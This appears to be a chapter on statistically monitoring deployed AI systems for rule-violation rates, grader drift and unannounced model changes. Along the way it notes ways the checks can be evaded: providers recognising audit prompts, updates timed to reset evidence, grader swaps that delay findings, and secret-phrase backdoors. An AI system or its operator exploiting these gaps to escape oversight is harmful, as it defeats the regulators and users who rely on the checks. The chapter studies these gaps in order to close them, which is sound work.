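Prediction-powered inference estimates a rate from many machine labels and a few human ones, without estimating s and f. People label a random subsample, and the overseer uses the difference between their labels and the grader's to correct the overall figure. Suppose a grader flags 8% of 100,000 conversations. In a subsample of 1,000, it flags 8.2% and people find violations in 5.1%. The grader's figure is 3.1 points too high, so the corrected rate is 8 − 3.1, or 4.9%.

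*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a refined version that multiplies the grader's labels by a tuning number before using them. When this number is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any value fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is biased, though a poor grader saves less human work. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planners who treat machine labels as correct overestimate their chance of detecting an effect and choose samples that are too small.

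A uniform subsample helps little when the limit is 10 per 100,000. A thousand random conversations would probably contain neither a violation nor a flag, so the correction would be zero whether the grader was good or bad. The overseer should instead have people review all flagged conversations and a random fraction of the rest, and give the second group more weight. Suppose they confirm 12 of the 20 flags and find one missed violation in a random tenth of the unflagged conversations. That violation counts as ten, so the estimate is 22 per 100,000. The estimate is still very uncertain, because it would have been 12 if the sample had not included that one conversation.

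### Correcting a test that never stops

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the same correction to betting tests. The gambler first settles each bet using the machine's label. If the conversation is then selected for human review, which happens with a known probability π, the gambler adds a correction:

factor = e(machine label) + [e(human label) − e(machine label)] / π

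Here e is the factor by which the original bet would multiply the wealth. Conversations without human review get only the first term. On average, the factor equals the one the overseer would get if humans labeled every conversation, so the limit on false declarations still holds. The overseer can also retrain the grader or change π during the test, as long as each choice uses only past data.

The wealth must never become negative, which restricts the choice of π. In the running example, a violation doubles the wealth. If the machine flags a conversation and a reviewer clears it, the factor multiplying the wealth is positive only if π was at least about 50%. Reviewing every flagged conversation easily meets this condition. Unflagged conversations can have a much lower π, but if π is 1%, a single violation that the machine missed and a reviewer found would multiply the wealth by about 101,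 enough by itself for the test to declare a breach. The guarantee would still hold, but few regulators would want to defend that decision. Smaller bets would avoid this problem but slow the test, while more reviews would require more human work.

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that classifies forest cover, and gradually corrupted the correct labels to imitate a worsening model. About 0.5% of cases had human labels. The corrected test detected the rise in errors much sooner than a test that used only the human labels. A test that used the machine's labels without correction raised an alarm even sooner, but this was a false alarm, raised with high confidence before the error rate had crossed the limit.

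That test applies to the error rate at every moment. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, instead monitor the average error rate since deployment. In each round they combine a few human labels with many machine labels, and they raise an alarm when the lower bound on the average exceeds a baseline by more than a set tolerance. They make no assumption about the quality of the machine labels. Each round has equal weight in the average, however busy it was.

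This method works poorly for rare behaviors. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for monitoring software, derives the bound for a fixed limit. With its simplest choice of bets and a 1% error allowance, the bound is below the observed average by at least 6.5 divided by the number of batches, however many conversations each batch contains. Detecting that a system with a rate of 20 per 100,000 exceeds a limit of 10 per 100,000 would therefore take at least 65,000 batches. This margin matters much less when failure rates are 10% or 20%.

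The newest methods also choose which conversations people should label. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, send each case to a human with a probability proportional to how uncertain its label is, but never below a fixed minimum. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow a confidence sequence to 10 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. Ten percentage points is 10,000 per 100,000, so these label counts don't carry over to the running example, but the sampling rule does. Suppose half of flagged conversations and 5 in 100,000 unflagged ones contain violations. Uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation, is then about 70 times as high for a flagged conversation, so each flagged conversation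 should be about 70 times as likely to be reviewed.

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. But reviewers can make mistakes too, and the review process can lead them to make the same mistakes as the machine. In the study of recommenders, the labeling form showed people the machine's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the human labels toward it. An overseer can reduce this bias by hiding the verdict and mixing flagged conversations with unflagged ones, so that reviewers don't know which are which.

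## Detecting changes to the model, its configuration or its grader

When the measured rate of violations rises, the system may have become worse, its users may be making different requests, or the grader may be labeling conversations differently. A CUSUM raises the same alarm in each case. If a developer changes the system during a test without telling anyone, the evidence record combines results from two systems.

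### What can change a measured rate

| What changes | How it can alter the measured rate |
|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can make the model more or less willing to break a rule |
| System prompt | One new instruction can affect the answers to every request |
| Filters | A looser filter lets through violations it used to block |
| Tools | A new tool gives an agent new opportunities for misconduct |
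| Routing | More requests may go to a model with a higher violation rate |
| Numerical precision | Storing the weights with fewer digits saves money but shifts the probabilities of tokens |
| Serving software | A bug can corrupt answers or delete the model's earlier reasoning |
| User traffic | Users may send riskier requests to an unchanged system |
| Grader | The same conversation may get a different label |

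New weights usually come with a new version number, but most other changes can happen without one. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got answers from the chatbot Grok while it was running on a modified system prompt. Two of these changes were officially attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A duty to announce changes would have helped little in the two cases attributed to employees, because a company can't announce a change its managers don't know about.

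Faults in the serving system can have similar effects. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, with a growing impact from August 29. A second bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 3 in late August and early September. Anthropic eventually traced the problems to three bugs, which InfoQ (2025) locates in the infrastructure, the routing logic and the software that compiles the model's program. At their peak the faults affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

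Anthropic reported worse answers and did not report more forbidden ones, but a fault on this scale could push a complying system over its limit. Suppose a system normally has 5 violations per 100,000 conversations, and a fault raises the rate to 60 per 100,000 in 16% of conversations. The overall rate would then be 13.8 per 100,000, with no change to the weights.

In spring 2026, three changes altered the behavior of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

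- From March 4 to April 7, the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, was medium instead of high.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.
- From April 16 to April 20, the system prompt told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

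Claude Opus 4.6 ran in five successive configurations in under seven weeks, because the first two periods overlapped. Only the first configuration lasted long enough for the 19-day fixed plan in the running example. At first, Anthropic's staff found it hard to distinguish the resulting complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and their evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

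### Detecting unannounced changes from outside

An outsider can look for changes to a model by sending it requests, without seeing its weights. The 2025 method uses the probabilities from which the model draws its next token. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. Server load and differences between machines make these values vary even when nobody has changed anything, so the auditor repeats the request, for example ten times in each of two periods.

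Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the average log probability of token i in the two periods, and m the number of different tokens that appeared. The test measures the average difference

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

To test whether S is too large to be chance, the auditor shuffles the twenty records into two random groups of ten many times and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a larger S than the original groups did.

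A one-letter prompt is enough because further training or compression typically alters all of a model's weights, and therefore its response to almost any input. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models and found that the method could detect a single step of extra training. They estimated that hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a slightly less accurate test based on algebra questions.

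The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated hourly on that many endpoints, would raise over 200 false alarms a day. They therefore flagged a change only when S was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights.

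Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, or what changed. One was probably only a change in how software turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

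Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. The 2026 method needs only the model's visible output. At temperature zero, a model gives most prompts the same first token every time. But for some prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call "border inputs", two tokens are almost exactly tied, and small rounding differences determine which one appears. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

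To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. The auditor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record the usual mix of answers, and three more times for each later check. If two tokens are equally likely, a prompt gives three identical answers by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The probability that five such prompts would all do so by chance is about 1 in 1,000.

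The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the mix of answers moved away from the original and stayed away for at least four days. They found 8 changed endpoints. A public changelog from the provider Together AI confirms one of these changes. On January 29, the company began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, even those that gave its full name and version number, to a different model with 14 billion.

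These results suggest roughly how often a change might interrupt a compliance test. The 2025 figures amount to 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the 2026 figures to about 2.4. At those rates, the chance of at least one change during a 19-day test is between 4% and 12%. Many of the endpoints belonged to companies that host other developers' models, and the researchers found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. Products such as ChatGPT may change more often, because their developers can also adjust the system prompt, filters and routing.

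Both methods test whether a model's responses to a few meaningless prompts have changed. They can't show whether the system now breaks a rule more often in real conversations, which is what a rate limit restricts. Moving a model to a different chip could change its response to the prompt "x" but leave the violation rate at 5 per 100,000. If a developer removed a filter that checks finished answers for weapons instructions, violations could double while the response to "x" stayed the same.

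Both methods also test the API, which may differ from the product that the public uses. Anthropic found that the Claude Code changes hadn't affected its API, so monitoring the API would have revealed none of them. Even inside Claude Code, a test with short, fresh sessions would have missed the bug that appeared after a session had been idle for an hour. A provider trying to avoid detection could also learn to recognize the test prompts and answer them consistently, though Chauvin and colleagues expect that getting caught doing so would damage its reputation more than undisclosed updates would.

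One proposal is to use a change-detection alarm to start a closer investigation. For a rate limit, this could mean grading more conversations from after the suspected change. The absence of an alarm shouldn't delay an investigation that the violation count already justifies.

### A test that tolerates small changes

An overseer who gets an alarm after every software update may soon stop investigating the alarms. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares behavior directly and tests only for changes larger than a chosen size. The auditor gives each prompt to both the approved version of a model and the current one. A scoring program then rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example by how toxic it is. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores come from distributions no further apart than a tolerance,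 ε.

The test is a bet like those in the earlier sections. A small neural network, φ, studies the scores from past prompts and learns which ones are more typical of the approved version. If the next prompt gets a score of b from the approved version and b′ from the current one, the auditor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the versions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most the tolerance ε, the numerator averages no more than 1 + ε, which is never greater than the denominator, e^ε. The gambler can therefore expect to make money only if the distance exceeds ε. The auditor declares a change when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/alpha.

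In the main experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B) and saved ten versions of each during the process. With no tolerance and a 5% error allowance, the test on Llama detected even the versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When they compared each original model with itself, false positives stayed below 5%.

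They also trained Llama further on five groups of unrelated tasks, and all five versions became more toxic. The most toxic version, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was worse than one deliberately trained to refuse less. The test detected all five versions every time at the lowest tolerance, 0.0038, which was the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached the true distance. For one version, the test gave false positives in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerance settings, which may be due to chance or to an error in estimating the true distance.

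The three original models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The mathematical limit on false positives doesn't depend on the model's age or size, but the number of samples needed to detect a change depends on how much the model's behavior shifts. Removing the safety training from a small model shifts its average toxicity a lot, while later updates to a better-trained model might shift it much less.

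A limit of 10 per 100,000 would be much harder to handle. The network's output always lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so for a yes-or-no violation the distance between two versions is smaller than the difference between their violation rates. A tolerance of 0.0038 would therefore allow any rise of less than 380 per 100,000, which is 38 times the limit. The auditor could set the tolerance to zero, but detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 at the 1% level would then take about 271,000 prompts on average, each answered by both versions. Comparing a system at 20 per 100,000 with the written limit takes only 119,000 conversations, because the auditor doesn't have to estimate a second rate.

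The test also flags improvements. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama's translations with those of Aya 23, a newer multilingual model, and nearly every run detected a difference after 100 samples because Aya's translations were much better. The researchers acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that activates only on a secret phrase. The test is most useful for a frequent behavior that can be scored automatically, when the auditor still has access to the approved version or its saved answers.

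### Whether version numbers mark the right boundaries

OpenAI's data on ChatGPT give some reason to doubt that regulators should treat each numbered version as a separate system, as they might naturally do. In the weekly rates that Williams and colleagues compared, the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median variation between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger, so the largest changes came with new models.

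The change between versions varied widely by category. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, while the rate of unsafe answers about self-harm barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5. Someone overseeing hateful content would have had good reason to treat GPT-5.1 as a new system.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt and other adjustments, not from users. This makes the data a poor guide to how much an unchanged model varies, but it strengthens the case against relying on version numbers, because OpenAI made these adjustments without changing the version number. Second, the weekly samples are too small to measure rare behaviors precisely. The researchers sampled about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A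 behavior with a constant rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in an average week, so its measured rate could triple from one week to the next by chance.

A recorded change would be a better boundary. The operator could keep a dated log of the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, routing shares and software in use, and attach the current entry to every graded conversation. The log wouldn't show which changes matter. If every entry counted as a new system, the test would have restarted four times for Claude Code between March 4 and April 20. But without a log, an overseer who sees the rate rise can't tell which changes came before it.

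Logs of the system won't show a change in its users. To distinguish this from a change in the system, the overseer can regularly send a fixed set of old requests through the live system. If the violation rate on these requests stays the same while the rate in real traffic rises, the cause is more likely to be the users or the grader. The set should consist of requests that the model often handles badly, because random requests would produce hardly any violations. If the system used to fail on 5% of them and now fails on 10%, a betting test at the 1% level needs about 220 answers to detect the difference. Since test suites predict real rates poorly, this result would help explain a rise in the real violation rate but couldn't measure it.

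### When the grader changes

Graders also change. When OpenAI compared its models on one set of difficult prompts, it had to recompute the GPT-5 results because its graders had changed since the original report. An overseer who uses a commercial model as a grader may not know about such a change. If the new grader is stricter, a compliant system can appear to breach its limit.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the grader has changed or the product has gotten worse. People label a fixed set of examples before monitoring starts, and the current grader rescores them at regular intervals, in between its normal work. The examples and their human labels never change, so a worse product can't affect the gap between the grader's scores and the labels, and if that gap shifts, the grader must have changed.

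A gambler bets that the gap has moved from its starting value. Li's main dataset has five scoring criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the grader could become stricter or more lenient on each, so there are ten separate bets. With a 10% total error allowance, the grader alarm sounds when any of them turns $1 into $100. A separate set of bets watches for a fall in the product's scores. The two alarms lead to one of three verdicts:

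- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the grader alarm sounds before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is that the grader changed. The same verdict applies if only the grader alarm sounds.
- If the product alarm sounds and the grader alarm doesn't follow within that number of items, the verdict is that the product got worse.

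The waiting period matters because a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores, and the product alarm may sound first. Li tested the rule on sequences of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The fixed set had 200 examples, and the grader rescored one of them after every five items.

In one experiment, Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores overall. The rule detected the change in all 60 runs on the main dataset, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on a second dataset of text summaries. It never wrongly attributed the change to the product, but that error was easy to avoid here because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient grader raises them.

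In a harder test, the grader was the same model with a stricter scoring prompt. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other 10. With a waiting period of 50 items, it made this error 29 times. On the second dataset, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, the longer waiting period eliminated these errors.

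The fixed set must be large enough, and rescored often enough, to distinguish a grader change from a product change. Li simulated a grader change with a waiting period of 50 items. With 50 examples in the fixed set and one rescored after every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs. With 200 examples and one rescored after every five items, it never made this error on the same dataset.

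Li also compared the betting test with two other ways of monitoring the grader. The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, runs an ordinary 5% significance test on recent observations every time a new one arrives. Page–Hinkley is related to CUSUM, and Li set its threshold using 60 sequences in which nothing changed. The table gives results for the main dataset. The detection rates apparently exclude alarms that sounded before the change, which would explain why the betting test's rate is 97% here instead of 100%.

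| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the new grader version | Detected the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test produces false alarms because the overseer checks the results repeatedly, which also makes ordinary tests unreliable for the violation count. An overseer who monitors the grader this way would usually come to doubt a grader that hadn't changed, and an operator could cite each false alarm to contest the evidence against it.

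Li's rule has a serious weakness when used for compliance. If the grader changes and the product gets worse at the same time, the rule reports only the grader change. The product had also got worse in half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt. Li counts "grader" as the correct verdict in those runs too, reasoning that nobody can trust the product's scores until someone has checked the new grader. But an operator that controls the grader could delay a finding of breach by changing the grader. The overseer should therefore control the grader and keep grading after an alarm, using people or the old grader.

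The method also needs a different set of examples when violations are rare. Li's graders score ordinary answers for quality, so 200 typical examples contain plenty of variation. For a limit of 10 per 100,000, a random set of 200 conversations would almost certainly contain no violations, so the overseer would not notice if the grader started to miss them. Half the set could instead be confirmed violations. New false flags are harder to catch. A grader that starts wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations would double the apparent rate of a system at the limit, but 200 random harmless examples would have only a 2% chance of including one that the grader now flags. Harmless conversations that closely resemble violations would be more likely to reveal the change.

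An overseer can prevent most unannounced changes to the grader by running an open-weight one on its own computers, with the weights, prompt and software fixed. This grader may be less accurate than the best commercial models, and it will become outdated as new systems misbehave in ways it can't recognize. The overseer will eventually have to replace it, but can choose when to do so and run the old and new graders on the same conversations beforehand.

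## Whether evidence survives an update

Suppose graders have found 28 violations in 150,000 conversations, one short of the SPRT's cut-off for declaring a breach, and the operator then releases an update. If the count carries over and the system still commits violations at double the limit, it has about a 70% chance of reaching the cut-off within the next 6,000 conversations. If the count restarts at zero, the overseer will need roughly another 100,000 conversations to reach it. The operator will say that the 28 violations belong to a system that no longer exists, while the overseer may suspect the operator of timing the update to erase them.

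### The argument for starting again

The argument for a reset has three steps:

1. The record describes the system that produced it.
2. An update makes a different system.
3. The record is therefore no evidence about the new system.

Using past conversations to judge a system today assumes that the probability of a violation has stayed roughly the same. The assumption matters even if the system hasn't changed, because its users may have. After an update, the record also describes an earlier version of the system, and the record's value as evidence depends on how much that particular update weakens the assumption.

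Updates vary in how much they change a system's behavior. Correcting a typo in the system prompt changes the text that the model reads before every answer, so it can shift token probabilities, but there is little reason to expect it to double the violation rate. A retrained model may differ from its predecessor in almost every answer. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They list some changes that cannot substantially alter behavior, such as a new storage format or a faster algorithm, provided that the results are identical. That condition can easily fail, since the size of the server's batches was enough to change a model's answers in Thinking Machines' experiment.

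The old record may still be evidence about the new version, even when an update clearly makes a different system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing about safety arguments for autonomous systems, distinguish reasons to believe that a claim is false from reasons to doubt the support for it. An update is a reason for doubt because it weakens the inference from the old violations to the new version's rate, but it is not evidence that the new version complies.

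If an update adds a filter that only blocks finished answers, and the behavior in question can occur only in an answer that reaches the user, the overseer can still use the old evidence by running the filter on the stored conversations. If the filter blocks 20 of the 30 violations in a record of 186,000 conversations, the remaining 10 give a rate of 5.4 per 100,000. This estimate leaves out users who rephrase a blocked request and succeed. It is also too favorable if the operator designed the filter around those same 30 violations, so the overseer should run the filter on violations that the operator hasn't seen.

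After a model is retrained, its old record is weaker evidence but better than none. GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as OpenAI's simulation did, although the rate of lying about tools more than tripled. A predecessor's rate can help an overseer decide how many conversations to grade, but it is too unreliable to support a penalty.

If a test must limit false declarations against the new version, and nobody can guarantee how closely that version resembles the old one, then the test can count only the new version's conversations. The argument for a reset supports only this restriction, so the old record can still be used for other purposes.

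### Past breach and present compliance

An update cannot undo a breach that the overseer has already shown. If the evidence crossed the threshold on Monday and the operator released a new version on Tuesday, the 1% limit on false declarations still applies to Monday's decision.

Likewise, a past breach doesn't establish that the current version exceeds the limit. Evidence about the old version can still support a fine, because a fine penalizes what already happened. But to order the current version withdrawn, the overseer needs evidence about that version, or at least a rule that explicitly lets it restrict a provider's later releases after a breach.

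The overseer can also finish testing a version after the operator retires it. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and graders label 10,000 of them. After three days, a version has produced three million conversations and graders have labeled only 30,000, so the overseer can keep drawing random samples from the rest. This requires the operator to keep the logs of retired versions, which reduces users' privacy. Testing retired versions doesn't help with a small service whose graders already label every conversation.

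### One record for the service, or one for each version

If every version of a service must stay within the limit at all times, the null hypothesis is that each conversation has a violation probability of at most p0, given everything that happened before it, including any updates. Under that hypothesis, the gambler's expected profit is never positive, whichever version is running, so the gambler's wealth remains an e-process through any number of updates. The overseer doesn't need to correct for updates and may even change the bets when a new version arrives. When the wealth reaches $100, the overseer can declare that at least one version exceeded the limit at some time, but can't tell from this result which one did.

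If the limit applies to each version alone, the evidence starts again with each version, and so does the risk of error. With a 1% allowance for each, a provider that releases 20 complying versions could have up to an 18% chance of at least one false declaration. To keep the total at 1%, the overseer has to divide the allowance. One formula gives version number j

α_j = α / (j(j + 1))

The allowances shrink in the same way as the stakes of the gamblers who started on successive days, so the allowances never add up to more than α. The overseer declares version j in breach when a gambler who started with $1 on that version reaches j(j + 1)/α dollars. The table uses an α of 1% and a bet on 20 violations per 100,000. The averages ignore overshoot.

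| Version | Error allowance | Wealth needed | Average conversations to detect double the limit | Violations needed by the 30,000th conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | $200 | 137,000 | 12 |
| 2nd | 0.17% | $600 | 166,000 | 14 |
| 5th | 0.033% | $3,000 | 207,000 | 16 |
| 10th | 0.009% | $11,000 | 241,000 | 18 |
| 50th | 0.0004% | $255,000 | 322,000 | 23 |

If versions last long enough, the time needed to test each one grows slowly, and even the fiftieth takes less than three times as long as an undivided test. An overseer who knows that there will be exactly m versions can instead test each at α/m. With 12 versions, each test would need to reach $1,200, which takes about 184,000 conversations on average when the true rate is double the limit.

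An overseer could also refuse to divide the allowance, arguing that each release is the provider's own choice and the provider should bear the extra risk. That risk is modest for short-lived versions. A version exactly at the limit that retires after 30,000 graded conversations has only about a 0.04% chance of a false declaration, and 122 such versions in a year have about a 4.5% chance of at least one. But that is still more than four times the permitted chance of falsely accusing a provider that complied all year, and some of its releases may be urgent security fixes.

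### Updating faster than the test

An operator can exploit resets by never leaving a version in place long enough to test it. Suppose a system runs at double the limit and is updated after every 30,000 graded conversations, which is every three days in the running example. Each update resets the record and gives the new version the full 1% allowance. When a version is replaced, the gambler's wealth is at least $100 only if graders have found at least 11 violations. A system at double the limit averages 6, and its chance of reaching 11 is about 4%. The chance that the wealth reaches $100 at any point, including cases where it later falls back, is just under 5%.

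The overseer would catch about one version in 21, after two months on average. A single record for the whole service would reach the threshold in 13 days. If the overseer divides the allowance among versions using the formula above, an operator that updated every three days forever would have only about a 3% chance of ever facing a declaration, because the threshold rises with each version while each version still runs for only three days.

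A provider that often improves its product would escape the test in the same way, even without bad intentions. Claude Code went through five configurations in under seven weeks.

One remedy is to combine the evidence from all the versions. Suppose five successive versions each have 6 violations in 30,000 conversations. Each gambler ends with about $3.19, which proves nothing about any single version. But if each version's gambler had started with the previous one's winnings, the final wealth would be

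3.19 × 3.19 × 3.19 × 3.19 × 3.19 ≈ $330

This is enough to declare, at the 1% level, that at least one of the five versions exceeded the limit. The overseer has to include every version in order, because multiplying only the results that look bad would inflate the error rate. The rule also has to make such a finding sufficient to establish a breach. Otherwise the provider, though responsible for all five versions, can reply that nobody has proved a breach by any particular one.

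An update that resets the record erases incriminating evidence, which helps the operator when someone else has to prove a violation. But if the operator has to show compliance, the reset erases the evidence it needs. For example, an operator that needs about 30,000 conversations without a violation to show at 95% confidence that it meets the limit would never finish if it reset its own record every few days.

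### A repaired system with a bad record

Carrying over all the evidence can be unfair to an operator that fixes a fault. Suppose a version with a violation rate of 30 per 100,000 conversations produces 12 violations in its first 40,000, which brings the gambler's wealth to $75. The operator then releases a repaired version with a rate of 5 per 100,000, half the limit. If the wealth carries over, a single violation within the next 4,000 conversations or so brings it to $100. The repaired version has about a one in four chance of ever triggering a declaration, compared with less than one in 100,000 if the wealth restarted at $1.

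The declaration would be correct about the service, since the old version did exceed the limit. But the public would probably think it applied to the version in use, and the operator would learn that repairing problems promptly earns little credit. Keeping separate records for the service and the repaired version avoids this. The service's record would continue and could support a finding about the past, while a new record, starting at $1, would be the only basis for restricting the repaired version.

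A good predecessor causes the opposite problem, because its record can delay detection of a bad successor. CUSUM prevents this by resetting at zero, but it gives up the lifetime limit on false declarations. Dividing one dollar among successive gamblers keeps the limit. If the overseer starts a new gambler at each logged update instead of every day, each gambler starts with more money, because updates are less frequent.

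The old record can also guide the bets on the new version without counting as evidence against it. Suppose the old version ran at 40 per 100,000 and the overseer suspects the update changed nothing. A fresh gambler who bets on 40 needs about 18,000 conversations on average to detect a system running at that rate, while one who bets on 20 needs about 26,000. If the suspicion is wrong, the bets lose money, but the limit on false declarations still holds. However, a gambler who bets only on 40 will usually never detect a system running at 20, so the overseer should divide the money among several rates.

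### How long to test after a repair

In the 1990s, nuclear engineers faced the question of partial reuse with software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The software's failure rate had to be at most one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation in which the reactor has to shut down. Separately from the licensing process, the electricity company volunteered to show by testing that the software met this limit. Showing this at 99% confidence required about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure.

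If the software failed, engineers would have to fix the fault, and the regulator would want another test. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that this could be too lenient. Giving no credit for successes before the failure made the proposal seem cautious, but it also disregards the failure. If the same test is repeated enough times, any system will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. In the running example, an operator needs 46,000 clean conversations to show compliance at 99% confidence. If the operator could restart after each violation, a system with 13 violations per 100,000 conversations would eventually pass, after about 3 million conversations on average, or ten months.

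Their alternative is to keep counting. The rule pools all demands and all failures since testing began, and assumes that the repair left the failure rate unchanged. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely beforehand, showing a rate below one in 1,000 with 99% probability takes 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. The length of the next test therefore depends on when the failure occurred:

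| First failure | Further failure-free demands needed after the repair |
|---|---|
| 1st demand | 6,634 |
| 1,000th demand | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd demand | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd demand | 2,033 |

The next test is longer than the original if the failure comes early and shorter if it comes late. The number of conversations required is almost exactly inversely proportional to the limit. For a limit of 10 violations per 100,000 conversations, an operator would need about 46,000 conversations with no violations, or 66,400 with one.

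Littlewood and Wright preferred a stricter version for safety-critical software, which requires a high probability that the software will get through a stated number of future demands without failing, rather than a low failure rate. They chose a target that also takes 4,602 demands when nothing fails: about a 99% probability of no failures in the next 46. One failure raises the total to 9,229 and two raise it to 13,855, so the next test after a failure is always longer than the original, even if the software failed on the last demand. The two versions differ because a 99% bound on the failure rate leaves a 1% chance that the rate exceeds the limit by any amount, and the probability of getting through future demands depends on how large that excess could be.

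Assuming that a repair changes nothing is cautious if the repair works, because the operator gets no credit for removing a fault, but not if the repair introduces a worse fault, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge. They considered a realistic model of bad repairs hard to build and left it out. This omission is serious for language models, because retraining to remove one behavior could plausibly make another more common. When Richter and colleagues trained Llama further on unrelated tasks, all five resulting versions became more toxic.

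### Conservative Bayesian inference

The uniform prior is also open to dispute, since few people believe that a safety system is as likely to fail half the time as never. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs that evidence can support, such as "90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million", instead of a full prior distribution. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method reports the lowest confidence in the system that any of them gives after the test results are in.

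This caution greatly increases the amount of testing required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) recalculated the reactor example using only partial statements of the uniform prior. The full prior required 4,602 failure-free demands, while the conservative method required between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which statements they used. With one failure, the full prior required 9,229 demands and the conservative method between about 52,000 and 63,000. Under some sets of beliefs, no amount of later success was enough after a single failure.

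Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a new version of a self-driving car. Let a be the number of failure-free miles driven by the old version and b the number driven by the new one. The assessor states a confidence t that the old version meets an ambitious safety goal, g, and a confidence c that the new version is no worse than the old. In the worst case, the confidence that the new version meets the limit p0 is

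G / (G + B + S)

where the three terms stand for three possible situations:

- Both versions meet the goal: G = (t + c − 1) × (1 − g)ᵃ⁺ᵇ
- Both versions are just over the limit: B = (1 − t) × (1 − p0)ᵃ⁺ᵇ
- The old version was nearly perfect and the new one is just over the limit: S ≈ (1 − c) × (1 − p0)ᵇ

Failure-free miles on the old version reduce B but not S, because a nearly perfect old version would also have driven them without a failure. Only miles on the new version can rule out the last situation.

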